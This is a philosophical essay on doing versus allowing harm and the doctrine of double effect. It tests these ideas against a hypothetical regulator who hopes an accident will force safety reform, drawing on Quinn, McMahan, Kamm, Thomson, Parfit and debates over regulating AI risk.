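Kagan's objection to the doctrine is instead that nobody can define the distinction in a way that both fits our judgements and matters morally. On one test he considers, an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. Suppose a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne, so on this test the king does harm, although he clearly only allows it. The test gives an odd result for the official too. If she had never existed, somebody else would have had her job, and she would count as doing harm only if that person would have signed the order.

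Jonathan Bennett instead holds that an agent allows a harm if most of the ways she could have behaved would have led to it. Almost anything the official might do at her desk, apart from signing the order, would leave the gap open, so on this test she allows the accident. But the number of alternatives seems to have little moral importance, and Bennett himself didn't think the distinction mattered in itself. He thought killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. That wouldn't make the official's conduct less bad, since signing an order is very easy.

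Both tests also have trouble with Howard-Snyder's case in which an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to fire if the first hesitates. The victim would have died anyway, but the first assassin plainly killed him. Woollard concludes that such tests wrongly assume that a person's behaviour has to make the difference to whether the harm happens.

Woollard thinks Foot's account is more promising. Foot looks at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove something that would have stopped it, which Foot calls enabling, or if they could step in and don't. Woollard adds that for someone to count as allowing harm, the sequence must, roughly, depend on them only because they didn't do or supply something that would have stopped it.

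Experiments give some reason to distrust our judgements about these cases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one option as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when they described the same option as 400 people dying. Critics suspect that the doctrine rests on a similar effect, because failing to help looks like a missed gain and doing harm looks like a loss. Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to get an antidote before poisonous snakes reach the town, and one person is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to run that person over.

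### From removing a safeguard to not rescuing

Philosophers disagree more about removing a safeguard than about anything else the official might consider. Foot would seem to count it as allowing harm, because the danger comes from elsewhere. On Quinn's basic account, it is doing harm, because the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, argues that removing a barrier to harm sometimes does harm and sometimes only allows it. In his example, a person leaps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath. If the person's enemy takes the net away, he does harm. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, she only allows the first person to die. On McMahan's account, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either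 needs further effort from them or isn't working yet. The firefighter meets these conditions because she provided the net and it hadn't caught anyone when she moved it.

Suppose the official's agency sends its own engineers to watch the old plants every night, and she calls them off. The agency provided this protection and would have to keep providing it, so she would be allowing harm. The same is true if she cancels an order that was due to take effect next month. That seems right, because the workers would be as exposed as if she had never signed the order.

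Repealing a rule already in force is harder to classify. The operators bought the shut-offs, so it is doubtful that the agency provided them, even if it provided the rule. A shut-off that is switched on but has never had to stop a fault could count as already working or, like the net, as still waiting to work. McMahan's account doesn't clearly settle whether the repeal would cause harm or only allow it.

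Whether removing a protection does harm or only allows it seems to depend partly on whose protection it is. Critics of McMahan's examples say that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, so Woollard gives two cases in which the motive is the same. Someone is falling from a burning building towards a net, and a man needs the net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. If the net is his own and he takes it back, he only refuses to let someone else use it. If it belongs to the person who is falling, he does harm by taking it. While the rule is in force, the workers have a legal claim to working shut-offs, so the shut-offs are more like a net they own than one the official has lent them. Repealing the rule in the hope of an accident is therefore closer to doing harm than to allowing it.

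The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland instead put removing a barrier to harm in a separate category. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. On their view, repealing the rule would be harder to justify than never having made it.

Leaving the order unsigned is a clearer case of allowing, at least if we set aside the official's reasons. The accident may be years away, but Woollard argues that timing makes no difference. Someone who knows that a boulder will crush Charlie unless she frees him allows his death whether she drives past during the rockfall or several hours earlier. The official would have a weaker claim to be merely allowing harm if she renewed an old plant's licence after reading the inspectors' report, because she would be licensing a plant she knew to be unsafe.

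Withholding a warning usually counts as allowing harm too, since the official would only be keeping quiet. But if she orders an inspector not to publish his findings, or removes a page from a report that the workers would have read, she is stopping a warning that was already on its way. Matthew Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but as worse when the thing they need doesn't belong to the agent. The inspector's findings don't belong to the official, so on Hanser's view suppressing them would be worse than allowing harm.

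Suppose finally that the accident has begun and she could send rescue teams, but holds them back because a higher death toll would strengthen the case for reform. She would still only be allowing deaths, but doing so would be monstrous, and her position would be almost the same as that of Jones beside the bath.

McMahan ends with doubts about the whole distinction. He compares killing one person to save two with letting the two die, and finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the additional life that would be lost. Someone who shares his doubt will see less difference between causing the accident and leaving the gap open. That could make the official's plan look worse or make causing the accident look better, and the doubt alone isn't enough to decide between these conclusions.

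### Quinn's train

So far, the official's reasons haven't affected whether leaving the order unsigned counts as allowing. Quinn thinks they can, and he makes an exception to his basic account for people who could stop a dangerous object but let it continue because they want it to.

In Quinn's example, you are on a train, on your way to save people from drowning, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you don't, because you need it to reach the people who are drowning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn believes that you kill the person, because the train acts as your agent. If you had left the brake alone for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else pulling it, he thinks you would only have let the person die.

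The two officials described earlier leave the same order unsigned, one because of the cost and the other because she is counting on an accident. If the operators fitted shut-offs at their own expense, only the official who wants an accident would be disappointed. On Quinn's view, the official who objects to the cost merely allows the accident, while the one who wants it does the harm herself by acting through the plant.

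The uncertainty about whether there will be an accident wouldn't excuse the official. Someone who poisons a man's meals and kills him is still a killer, even if the man had a 20 per cent chance of surviving. If the official counts as doing harm, she needs a much stronger justification. In the invented calculation, an accident saves about twelve lives for each one it takes, after accounting for backfire. Saving two lives doesn't justify pushing a boulder onto one man, but the doctrine doesn't specify how many lives would be enough.

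Quinn's claim is open to objections. The official doesn't ride on the plant or steer it. Other people own it and run it for their own purposes, and one of them would have to make a mistake for a disaster to happen. Quinn could reply that the official has the power that matters, since a single order from her would remove the danger.

But if that power is enough, the claim may apply to too many people. Jones could easily lift his cousin out of the water and wants him to stay there, so perhaps the water acts as Jones's agent and Jones kills the boy. This would explain why Jones seems as bad as Smith, but it would also mean that Rachels's example of letting die is really a case of killing. Most people would say that someone who leaves a child to drown for an inheritance intentionally allows the death. If wanting a death always turned allowing into doing, the distinction would largely repeat the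 doctrine of double effect, which already deals with intended harm.

It also seems strange that the official could go from killing to letting die just by changing her mind. She might hope for an accident on Monday and no longer want one by Friday, though the order stayed in her drawer all week. Quinn's defenders can answer that her wish affects what she is likely to do next. If an operator offered to fit shut-offs voluntarily, an official who was counting on an accident would have a reason to discourage him.

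A variation on the train example raises another problem. You are treating wounded passengers at the back of the train, and a bomb will explode if it stops. You need the train to keep moving, but staying with the passengers seems no worse than it would have been without the bomb, even if someone is on the track ahead. This suggests that we should ask whether your plan depends on the harm rather than on the train's moving. That change would not help the official, because her plan depends on the accident.

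These objections make it doubtful that the official literally kills the workers by leaving the order unsigned. But Quinn points out that people who let others die usually have a reason that doesn't depend on anyone dying, such as a lack of time or money. The rescue worker would be delighted if Charlie got free by himself. The official has no such reason. Because she wants the accident, she lacks the usual excuse for allowing harm, even if wanting it doesn't turn allowing into doing.

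### Bystanders, officials and developers

How much someone may allow also depends on who they are. Suppose an engineer with no connection to the agency discovers the fault at an old plant. If reporting it would end his career, he could reasonably say that a stranger isn't always morally required to sacrifice so much. But he has no such excuse if he only has to make an anonymous phone call.

The official's excuse is weaker still. On Woollard's view, we need permission to allow harm so that our bodies and belongings are truly ours. The power to sign a safety order doesn't belong to the official in that sense, since the public gave it to her to protect people like the workers. A man who refuses to lend his net at least keeps something of his own, whereas she would only be refusing to use a power she holds for others. A parent who doesn't feed a child also merely allows harm, but hardly anybody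 thinks this makes the neglect less serious.

The official's role might even make her omission a way of doing harm. Foot remarked that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and doesn't just allow it to be spoiled. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) explains this by treating his absence as the start of a short sequence that ruins the show. Similarly, people take jobs at the old plants and buy houses nearby partly because they assume someone is checking that the plants follow the safety rules. Without an agency, they might have looked into the danger themselves. If the agency's silence leaves them less safe than they would have been with no agency at all, the official is doing more than declining to help.

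Officials may sometimes let people in their care die. *What have I done?* contrasts authorities who refuse to pay a ransom with the terrorist who kills the hostages in response. There is clearly a moral difference between them. But the authorities' policy doesn't depend on the hostages dying, and they would be glad if every hostage escaped.

A developer whose own product fails is in a different position again. Suppose the company that made the control system for the old plants believed it was safe, then discovers a dangerous fault and tells nobody. Its silence now is an omission, but if the system fails, a product it sold will have killed people. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. Jason Hanna discusses it using the example of a woman who has put poison in a teapot, which her victim will drink from this afternoon unless she warns him.

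Hanna thinks that she must warn him even if that means letting five strangers drown. Ordinarily she should save five people rather than one, so failing to undo her own harm is worse than merely allowing harm. But she may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink from the teapot. If failing to warn them were the same as killing them, she would be choosing between killing one and killing five, and it would seem better to kill one. Her duty to warn is therefore stronger than a bystander's but weaker than her duty not to kill.

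It is hard to explain why the duty should have this middling strength. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) reports Hanna's finding that arguments against treating such omissions as merely allowing harm tend to imply that they are the same as doing it, while arguments against treating them as doing harm tend to imply that they merely allow it. Ingmar Persson suspects that there is something self-indulgent about worrying more about one's own wrongs than about other people's. Still, most of us would expect the company to recall its control system before it gave money to flood victims, but wouldn't expect a stranger who heard about the fault to give it the same priority.

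The anonymous company head in Russell's story would be in the developer's position if his own AI caused the disaster. He couldn't excuse himself by saying that a rival would otherwise have built the same system, just as the assassin can't excuse himself by pointing to his colleague across the street. Woollard argued in 2023 that the way the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that don't exist yet. That leaves room for disagreement about a system that acts in ways nobody planned, but much less about a company that knows of a dangerous fault and keeps selling the product.

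### When allowing is still wrong

The official could also argue that, on her figures, signing the order would lead to an expected loss of 550 lives. If the rescue worker may leave Charlie to save two people, she could say, then she may leave the workers exposed to save hundreds.

The rescue worker has to choose because she can't both free Charlie and reach the hospital in time. The official, however, can sign the order and still ask the legislature for new rules. Signing takes nothing away from her other efforts and only makes the accident less likely. The 550 lives count against signing only if she may treat the accident as a way of saving people, and the distinction between doing and allowing can't establish that she may.

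If her only team of engineers were busy at a plant that was already leaking, she would have the same reason as the rescue worker for leaving the other plants as they were. But her order would cost the operators only a modest sum, and protecting the workers is her job. She has to sign it unless the workers' deaths can count in favour of leaving them exposed.

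## Whether the victims are used as a means

The official's plan, which she expects to save 550 lives, relies on other people's deaths to change the legislature's mind. If no old plant has an accident, the legislature has no new reason to reconsider. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises this objection in a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, which suggests using accidents to win a ban on dangerous AI research.

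Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who fears that AI will destroy humanity but knows that no party is strong enough to ban it. He thinks an accident is the most likely way to win support for a ban, so he reads the safety rules as requiring very little. In her view, he seems to use the people harmed in the accident as a mere means to benefit everyone else. Another regulator might read the rules just as loosely to promote economic growth. According to the doctrine of double effect, that regulator wouldn't be using anyone, because he wouldn't intend an accident.

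But a regulator who only wants growth does nothing to make an accident useful, which means severe enough to trigger a ban but not so severe that it threatens humanity's survival. Vredenburgh concludes that if decision-makers refuse to use people as a means, our survival will be left largely to luck. She doubts that politicians will ban AI simply by thinking ahead. Each new system adds very little risk, so politicians who judge one system at a time may never find one worth stopping. Her conclusion therefore depends on there being no way to persuade them without an accident.

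In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't respond to the charge that Vredenburgh's regulator uses people, though they answer her on other matters, such as how to take precautions against a risk that builds up slowly. They come closest when they tell Sterri and Skjelbred that they support neither causing nor allowing accidents.

That is a good defence of someone who drafts a bill in advance and publishes it the day after an accident, since she hasn't exposed anyone to danger. It doesn't cover a legislator who votes against licensing AI companies because she wants the accidents that licensing would prevent. She would be doing the same thing as Vredenburgh's regulator.

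### Two groups of untreated patients

Quinn compared a similar pair of cases in his 1989 paper on double effect. In both, a new disease is threatening people's lives, and there aren't enough resources to study it and treat everyone. In one case, doctors treat only the patients who are easiest to cure, because that will save the most people. In the other, doctors leave the difficult cases untreated so that they can watch how the disease develops, and they expect what they learn to do just as much good in the long run. Neither group tells the untreated patients about the decision or asks for their consent.

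Most people find the conduct of the doctors studying the disease harder to accept. Both groups only withhold treatment, and the results are the same, so neither the distinction between killing and letting die nor the outcome can explain the difference.

Quinn explains the difference by asking what each group of doctors needs from its patients. The doctors studying the disease need the difficult cases to stay ill, because the study would fail if those patients recovered on their own. The doctors rationing supplies would be delighted by such a recovery.

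He calls the more troubling kind of conduct harmful direct agency. It has three parts:

- The agent deliberately involves people in something.
- He does so because their involvement will further his purpose.
- They come to harm at least partly as a result.

Agency is indirect if the agent doesn't involve people for such a purpose, or if what he intends for them isn't what harms them. Quinn holds that direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does equal harm. His test applies to inaction too, as the medical cases show. The official is like the doctors studying the disease, because she leaves people in danger for what their deaths will achieve. An official who leaves the same order unsigned because shut-offs are expensive is more like the doctors short of supplies, although expense is a much worse excuse than a shortage.

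Quinn also distinguishes between profiting from people's presence and removing them as an obstacle. In one of his cases, a woman in labour will die unless a surgeon crushes the skull of the fetus. The surgeon acts on the fetus deliberately, but its presence is the problem and gives him no advantage. But the terror bomber's plan works only if there are people in the city. Quinn thinks this difference may be why many people judge the surgeon less harshly. The official resembles the bomber here too, because an accident at the old plants would be worth taking to the legislature only if people worked there or lived nearby.

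Quinn's reason for this comes from Kant's idea that we must treat people as ends and not merely as means. According to the abstract of his paper, direct agency involves an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes". People may give their lives for a cause, and we admire them for it, but Quinn thinks the choice should normally be theirs.

### The beggar and the men of Tuskegee

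In a simpler example from Philippa Foot, researchers let a beggar die so that they can use his body for medical research. They never touch him, and many others have walked past him that day without giving him anything. The passers-by may be selfish, but letting him die because his death is useful seems a different and more sinister kind of wrong.

Something close to this happened in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, where the US Public Health Service began in 1932 to follow about 400 Black men with syphilis, along with about 200 who didn't have it, to learn what the disease does when untreated. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". Penicillin became the standard cure for syphilis in the 1940s, but the researchers didn't offer it and took steps to stop the men from getting it elsewhere. The study continued until 1972, when a former employee of the service took the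 story to the press. By a commonly cited count, 28 of the men had died of syphilis by then, and about 100 more had died of complications.

The researchers didn't infect anyone, but hardly anybody now thinks that this excuses them. They also lied to the men and obstructed their treatment, though, so the case doesn't show that using people is wrong in itself. For that, we need a milder hypothetical case, in which a doctor brings a cure to a poor town but withholds it so that she can take notes. She doesn't lie to anyone or stop them from going elsewhere. Her conduct still seems appalling, even if the notes later save lives.

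When the story came out, Congress held hearings, and in 1974 it passed a law that led to much stricter rules on consent and independent review of research. The legislators used what had happened to the men, just as the official does if she goes back to her legislature the morning after an accident. But they had done nothing to bring about the harm, so they didn't use the men in Quinn's sense. Nobody concludes from the new rules that the researchers were right to leave the men untreated.

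### What does the teaching

The researchers in Tuskegee learned from the men's bodies. Nobody would learn anything of that kind from the workers, because the official's engineers already know what happens when a plant without shut-offs fails. The deaths would have their effect by frightening people elsewhere, which makes her plan more like terror bombing than medical research.

*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) describes a well-known difficulty that Jonathan Bennett raised about terror bombing. The bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. If they then came back to life, his plan would still have worked. The official could make the same defence. She needs the legislators to believe that a hundred people have died, and she would be very relieved if the victims turned up safe after the vote. Perhaps, then, she intends only the belief, and the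 deaths are a side effect.

Foot thought this sort of defence was ridiculous. In her example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water rises behind him, and the people trapped inside have dynamite. They can't say that they don't intend to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. His death is too close to what they intend. But Foot admitted that it is hard to say how close an effect must be to count as intended.

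Quinn's test is meant to avoid the question of whether the bomber intends the civilians' deaths or only their apparent deaths. Either way, he certainly intends his bombs to explode among them, and that is what kills them. Similarly, the official wants an accident to happen to the people at an old plant, whatever she hopes for them afterwards.

Fischer and colleagues doubt that Quinn's test avoids the problem altogether. They imagine a bomber whose final approach to a city produces an optical illusion that convinces the enemy's leaders the city has been destroyed. Once he begins the approach, he can't stop the bombs from falling. The civilians contribute nothing to the illusion, so according to the test he doesn't use them, yet the raid seems just as bad as ordinary terror bombing.

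In this case, the official may not be using the workers, because pictures of a burning plant might frighten the legislature whether or not anyone was inside. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, suggests asking whether she would have been less likely to go ahead if she had believed that nobody would die.

Bennett shows that the answer to whether a bomber would still attack if he believed nobody would die depends on which of his other beliefs change too. If a terror bomber believed this but still expected the enemy to lose heart, he would go ahead, and so would a bomber attacking a factory. If each man also gave up every belief he connects with the deaths, both would stay at home, because the factory bomber thinks he can't destroy the factory without killing the people next to it. Their answers differ only if the other beliefs they give up are just those about what the deaths would lead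 to. The terror bomber would then stay at home because he would no longer expect the enemy to lose heart, while the factory bomber would still attack.

Bennett can't see why such a fine distinction should matter morally. He adds that both bombers would be glad to hear of many deaths, the terror bomber because he needs them and the factory bomber because they are evidence that he hit his target.

The two officials are easier to distinguish. The official who objects to the cost saves the money whether or not an accident happens, so deaths wouldn't be evidence that the official had succeeded.

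The official who is counting on an accident can't justify leaving people in danger without warning them, whether or not she needs the deaths. If she says a fire at an empty plant would have served her just as well, the deaths are no use to her and she has no reason to leave people there. She could warn the neighbours and tell the workers to stay away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, plausible versions of the doctrine require people to minimize harm even when they don't intend it. If she says instead that the legislators would ignore a fire that killed nobody, she needs the deaths and is using the people who die.

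### Is it better not to be used?

The regulator who wants growth lets as many people die as the regulator who wants a ban, and he does it for money. It would be strange if this motive made his conduct acceptable, though Vredenburgh's contrast might seem to favour him.

Fischer and colleagues make this point with several stories about a bomb in a library. In one, we want to save some valuable books, so we ask Mary to fetch a box without telling her that the bomb is inside. She carries it far enough from the books before it explodes and kills her. In another, we pick up the bomb ourselves, put it on the table where Mary is working and run away. We use Mary in the first story but not in the second, since the books would have been just as safe if she had gone home. Yet leaving the bomb on her table hardly seems easier to justify. Fischer and colleagues suggest that it seems so objectionable partly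 because her death serves no purpose.

Bennett, quoted in E-International Relations, later made a similar remark. He wrote that someone who kills people as a side effect is "treating them as nothing", which is in a way worse than treating them as means.

These are good reasons not to accept "I wasn't using them" as an excuse, and it isn't one under double effect, which requires even unintended harm to be in proportion to the good pursued. A modest saving for the operators isn't worth an even chance of a hundred deaths, so the official who objects to the cost is also acting wrongly. So is a regulator who wants growth, unless the growth is worth the lives it puts at risk. The objections show that there are other serious ways to wrong people besides using them, not that using them is harmless.

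McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thinks Quinn's test is broadly right but too lenient in some cases. Quinn limits it to acts that violate a right the victim already has, because otherwise it would rule out practices such as summoning people for jury service. In McMahan's counterexample, a woman finds an accident victim who needs first aid within five minutes. Helping him carries a one in ten thousand chance of catching a fatal disease from his blood. She is willing to take that risk until she sees he carries an organ donor's card. Two of her friends need transplants, so she only calls an ambulance, knowing he will live just long enough for surgeons to use his organs.

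She would have been entitled to refuse because of the risk, so the man seems to have no right to her help. Quinn's version of the doctrine therefore gives no special objection to her refusing so that his organs can be used. McMahan thinks there plainly is one. On his own version, the objection arises if someone intends to affect a person in a way that is bad for that person, or in a way that the agent believes will cause them significant harm or make it very likely. It disappears if the person affected has consented, has a duty to accept the harm or is guilty of something that makes them liable to it.

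The official can't use this disagreement to defend herself, because protecting the workers is her job and they have a right to it. But it matters for people who have no such duty, like the outside engineer who would lose his career by reporting the fault. If he would otherwise have risked his career to report it, but keeps quiet because he wants the accident, McMahan would still object, whereas Quinn might not.

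Another of McMahan's examples shows why the official can't excuse herself by saying that each worker's risk is small. A man asks his wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows. If the man ignores a one in a million chance of lightning and his uncle is struck and killed, the death is bad luck. But if he sends his uncle out hoping for lightning, because he will inherit a fortune, his conduct is objectionable even though the risk is the same.

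### Acting because of an effect

Frances Kamm's subtler defence depends on the difference between doing something in order to produce an effect and doing it because the effect will occur. In her example, someone wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun, but she wouldn't hold it if she had to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Their sense of debt only removes a reason against something she wanted to do anyway.

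The official in the original case can't say this. The cost to the operators doesn't trouble her, so she has no independent reason to leave the order unsigned. She is like a hostess who dislikes parties and gives one only to put her friends in her debt.

Kamm's distinction better fits a different official, who would like to spare the operators the expense but wouldn't normally risk lives to do so. She realizes that an accident might lead to stronger rules, and decides that, on balance, she can leave the order unsigned. She isn't trying to bring about an accident, and if an operator offered to install shut-offs, she would let him. A legislator could reason the same way if she voted against licensing because of its cost, and accepted the extra accidents because one might lead to a ban.

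Perhaps neither the official nor the legislator intends an accident. But the money is far too little to justify the official's decision. Her justification rests almost entirely on the good that would come from people's deaths, and the workers could ask why that should count in favour of exposing them to danger. Kamm doesn't think that such benefits always count. She accepts that a man's organs might save several people if he died, but denies that this would justify killing him. Kamm's distinction is more useful to the legislator, who may have substantial reasons for preferring a cheaper law and can defend it without mentioning accidents.

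### Whether intentions can make an act wrong

Judith Jarvis Thomson rejects the idea behind all these tests, that whether an act is permissible depends on the agent's intentions. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) quotes her story of a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. We tell him that he may if he intends to destroy the target, but not if he intends to kill the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson writes, because the pilot asked about the bombing and we told him to examine his own mind.

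T. M. Scanlon also thinks that intentions generally don't settle whether an act is permissible, though they are relevant when we judge how well someone deliberated. On this view, a person can do something permissible for a terrible reason, and we should criticise her reasoning without saying that she ought to have acted differently. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, adds that people can do some clearly permissible things for the reasons that Quinn condemns. For example, the official may leave the gap open while her only engineers are busy at a leaking plant. It would be absurd to make her call them away because she secretly hopes for an accident in the meantime.

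McMahan replies that most people throughout history haven't found it strange to say that a bad intention can make an act wrong. He agrees that the pilot shouldn't decide what to do by examining his own intentions, since someone who wants to act rightly usually makes that decision before forming an intention. But a pilot who already plans to kill the children can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and the answer is no.

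McMahan also gives a case in which ignoring intentions leads to an implausible result. A man is about to be murdered, and you could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil will break several of your bones. You are entitled to refuse. But you are unusually generous and would normally accept the broken bones. You refuse only because surgeons could use his organs to save several other people. If intentions don't matter, your refusal is still permissible, but McMahan thinks most of us would disagree.

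He continues the story to answer Kamm's argument that a terror bomber's victims have no right that the bomber act for a better reason, because his reason makes no difference to what happens to them. Suppose you now decide to shoot the man yourself, so that the murderer doesn't damage his organs. Killing him still seems wrong, even though he would have died at that moment anyway and it makes no difference to him who kills him. If Kamm's argument were sound, it would also count against the distinction between killing and letting die, which she accepts.

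Philosophers disagree about this. McMahan thinks that believers in double effect are now probably a minority among moral philosophers. When he was an editor of the journal *Ethics*, from 2000 to 2007, some younger philosophers submitted papers that dismissed the doctrine in a footnote. Anyone who condemns the official only because of her intention therefore relies on a disputed view.

But the official who wants an accident gains little if Thomson and Scanlon are right that intentions make no difference to permissibility. Leaving the order unsigned is then permissible for her only if it is also permissible for the official who objects to the cost. It isn't permissible for that second official, because a hundred lives are at risk and she could protect them cheaply.

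The official would have to argue that the accident's effect on the legislature is itself a good reason to allow it, whatever she intends. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would accept that if her estimates were right. Scanlon need not, because he thinks that a principle permitting attacks on military targets, even when some civilians will die, doesn't extend to killing civilians to break the enemy's will. Similarly, people could accept a principle that lets an agency leave a danger in place when it needs its engineers somewhere more urgent, but they could reasonably reject one that lets it do so whenever their own deaths would persuade the legislature.

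### "Merely" as a means

We use people as means all the time, as when we buy a coffee or ask for directions. Kant objected to treating people merely as means, and the official might say that she doesn't do that, because she cares about the workers and would send every rescue team she had if an accident happened.

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) supports her on this point. For Parfit, we treat someone merely as a means if we regard them as a mere tool and would do anything to them that suited us, but not if moral beliefs or concern for the person limit in important ways what we would do. But he thinks "merely" is a poor guide to what is wrong. A gangster may regard the woman who sells him coffee as a mere tool and be ready to hurt her if it benefited him, yet he does nothing wrong in buying his coffee and paying for it. Parfit thinks that if it is wrong to harm people as a means to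 some end, it is wrong whether or not we are treating them merely as a means. The official's concern for the workers may make her a better person than the gangster without making her conduct any better.

Samuel Kerstein defends a stricter account that depends on whether the people being used could consent. Roughly, someone uses others merely as means if she ought to realise that they can't prevent it by refusing. People who are deceived or kept in ignorance can't do so. The workers don't know about the gap, so they can't demand shut-offs, resign or move away. On this account the official does use them merely as means, however much she cares about them. Whether they would have agreed if asked in advance is a separate question.

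Kerstein thinks that using someone merely as a means is a serious wrong, but he allows that other moral considerations can outweigh it.

### Whether enough lives override the constraint

In its traditional Catholic form, double effect forbids intentionally killing an innocent person whatever the consequences. Quinn's version only makes direct agency harder to justify. Many philosophers accept a similar position called threshold deontology, which holds that using people in harmful ways is wrong even when it would produce somewhat better results, but permissible when enough lives are at stake.

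The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that Britain could justify bombing German cities early in the Second World War as a "supreme emergency", but not later, when it was no longer in such danger. *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, a blog post on the argument, explains that the exception rests on necessity, since the bombers were the only weapon Britain's leaders had and their people's independence was in mortal danger.

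Critics of thresholds ask where the number comes from. If killing one person is justified only when it saves at least a thousand, then it is wrong when 999 people are in danger and permissible when one more is. Defenders can reply that the boundary is vague, like the one between a few trees and a forest, but that some cases still clearly fall on one side of it.

The official's case is much weaker than Walzer's. Germany was already at war with Britain, whereas she fears a disaster that may never happen, and she can ask the legislature for a fourth vote without an accident. Her expected benefit is also misleading about what the victims would achieve. Suppose that a hundred countries each had an accident like the one she is counting on, with the same invented probabilities as before. In about one country, reform would prevent the larger disaster. In 0.6 of a country, on average, a backfire would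 cause one that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In each of the remaining 98 or so, a hundred people would die without affecting whether the larger disaster happened.

On average this still saves lives, because the larger disaster is so deadly. But each accident would have about a 98 per cent chance of not affecting it. Someone who accepts a threshold could reasonably require a much better chance that the deaths will save anyone. In the familiar examples that make thresholds attractive, such as killing one person to stop a bomb from destroying a city, the killing is usually certain to work.

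If the larger disaster would kill all eight billion people, the threshold is much easier to meet. With the same probabilities, one accident that killed a hundred people would save 32 million lives in expectation. Hardly any threshold is that high, so someone who only compares expected deaths would have to say that the constraint no longer applies. But if the chance of reform were 10 per cent instead of 20, the same accident would lead to eight million more deaths in expectation. A threshold protects people from being used for small gains, but it does little to protect them from someone who fears the end of the world and is too confident about how a legislature will vote.

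### Verdicts on the regulator case

The table applies these views to the official's options and to two related cases. "Uses people" refers to the tests Quinn and McMahan propose. The last column assumes that saving enough lives can justify using people.

| Conduct | Uses people? | If intentions can't make an act wrong | If enough lives can justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a test that a plant will fail | Yes | Wrong, because it kills people to change votes | Needs the most lives |
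| Repealing the shut-off rule in the hope of an accident | Yes | Wrong | Needs nearly as many |
| Leaving the order unsigned, counting on an accident | Yes | Wrong, just as it would be if cost were the reason | Needs fewer, but her case falls short |
| Hiding the inspectors' report, counting on an accident | Yes | Wrong | About the same as leaving the order unsigned |
| Leaving the order unsigned because of the cost | No | Wrong, because the cost is modest | The saving is still too small |
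| An outside engineer keeping quiet, counting on an accident | Yes for McMahan, doubtful for Quinn | Permissible if speaking would cost him enough | Needs fewer lives than the official does |
| Going to the legislature after an accident | No | Permissible | Needs no such justification |

The first three rows have different thresholds because using people needs special justification, and so does killing them rather than letting them die. A person who ordered the test would do both. The official who leaves the order unsigned probably does only one, so saving fewer lives might be enough to justify it. That doesn't make her plan acceptable on the figures she has, because she can't say that it is likely to work or that it is the only option left.

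The engineer's case is the least certain. If speaking up would end his career, people who ignore intentions will say that he may keep quiet, even if he is secretly counting on an accident. McMahan would say that he may keep quiet to save his career but not to get the accident, so he doesn't necessarily have to report the fault. It is hard to see how he could be sure which reason he was acting on. If he could report the fault in an anonymous phone call, his career would not be at risk, and all the views agree that he should make the call.

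When the official goes to the legislature after an accident she tried to prevent, she uses the deaths without having put anyone at risk. She could still treat the victims badly, for example by showing photographs of the bodies against their families' wishes. But she can avoid that by asking the families first, and some may want to come with her.

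## Who may decide, and whether those at risk could agree

The official has not asked the workers or their neighbours whether they accept the risk. She might answer that they would have accepted it if asked early enough, because an accident at an old plant could make everyone in the region safer, including them. This is a better defence than her estimate of 550 lives saved, since it doesn't require other people's gains to outweigh anyone's death. She would be claiming that the policy is good for each person, judged before anyone knows who will be harmed.

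### A bargain everyone could accept

Suppose 300,000 people live in the region and a failure at a new plant would kill all of them. An accident at an old plant would kill a hundred, who could be any hundred of them, depending on the wind. The other invented numbers stay the same.

Leaving the gap open means an even chance of an accident, which adds one in 6,000 to each person's chance of dying. It also lowers the chance of the larger disaster by 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500, after allowing for backfire. Everyone therefore has a reason to agree, because each person is safer on balance.

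Now suppose that an accident at an old plant could harm only the thousand people who work there or live next door, and that an accident at one of the new plants could harm them too.

| Change in chance of dying | Everyone shares the risk | The thousand near the old plants | The other 299,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an accident at an old plant | +0.017 points | +5 points | 0 |
| From the larger disaster | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |
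| **Total** | **−0.183 points** | **+4.8 points** | **−0.2 points** |

The policy saves 550 lives on average in both versions, so the break-even formula gives the same result for both. But in the second version, the thousand people near the old plants have no reason to agree. Each person at risk would gain from the policy only if the same expected deaths were spread over more than 25,000 people. The original case is closer to the second version, and some of the workers are even worse off, because they live too far from the new plants to gain anything.

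### The survival lottery

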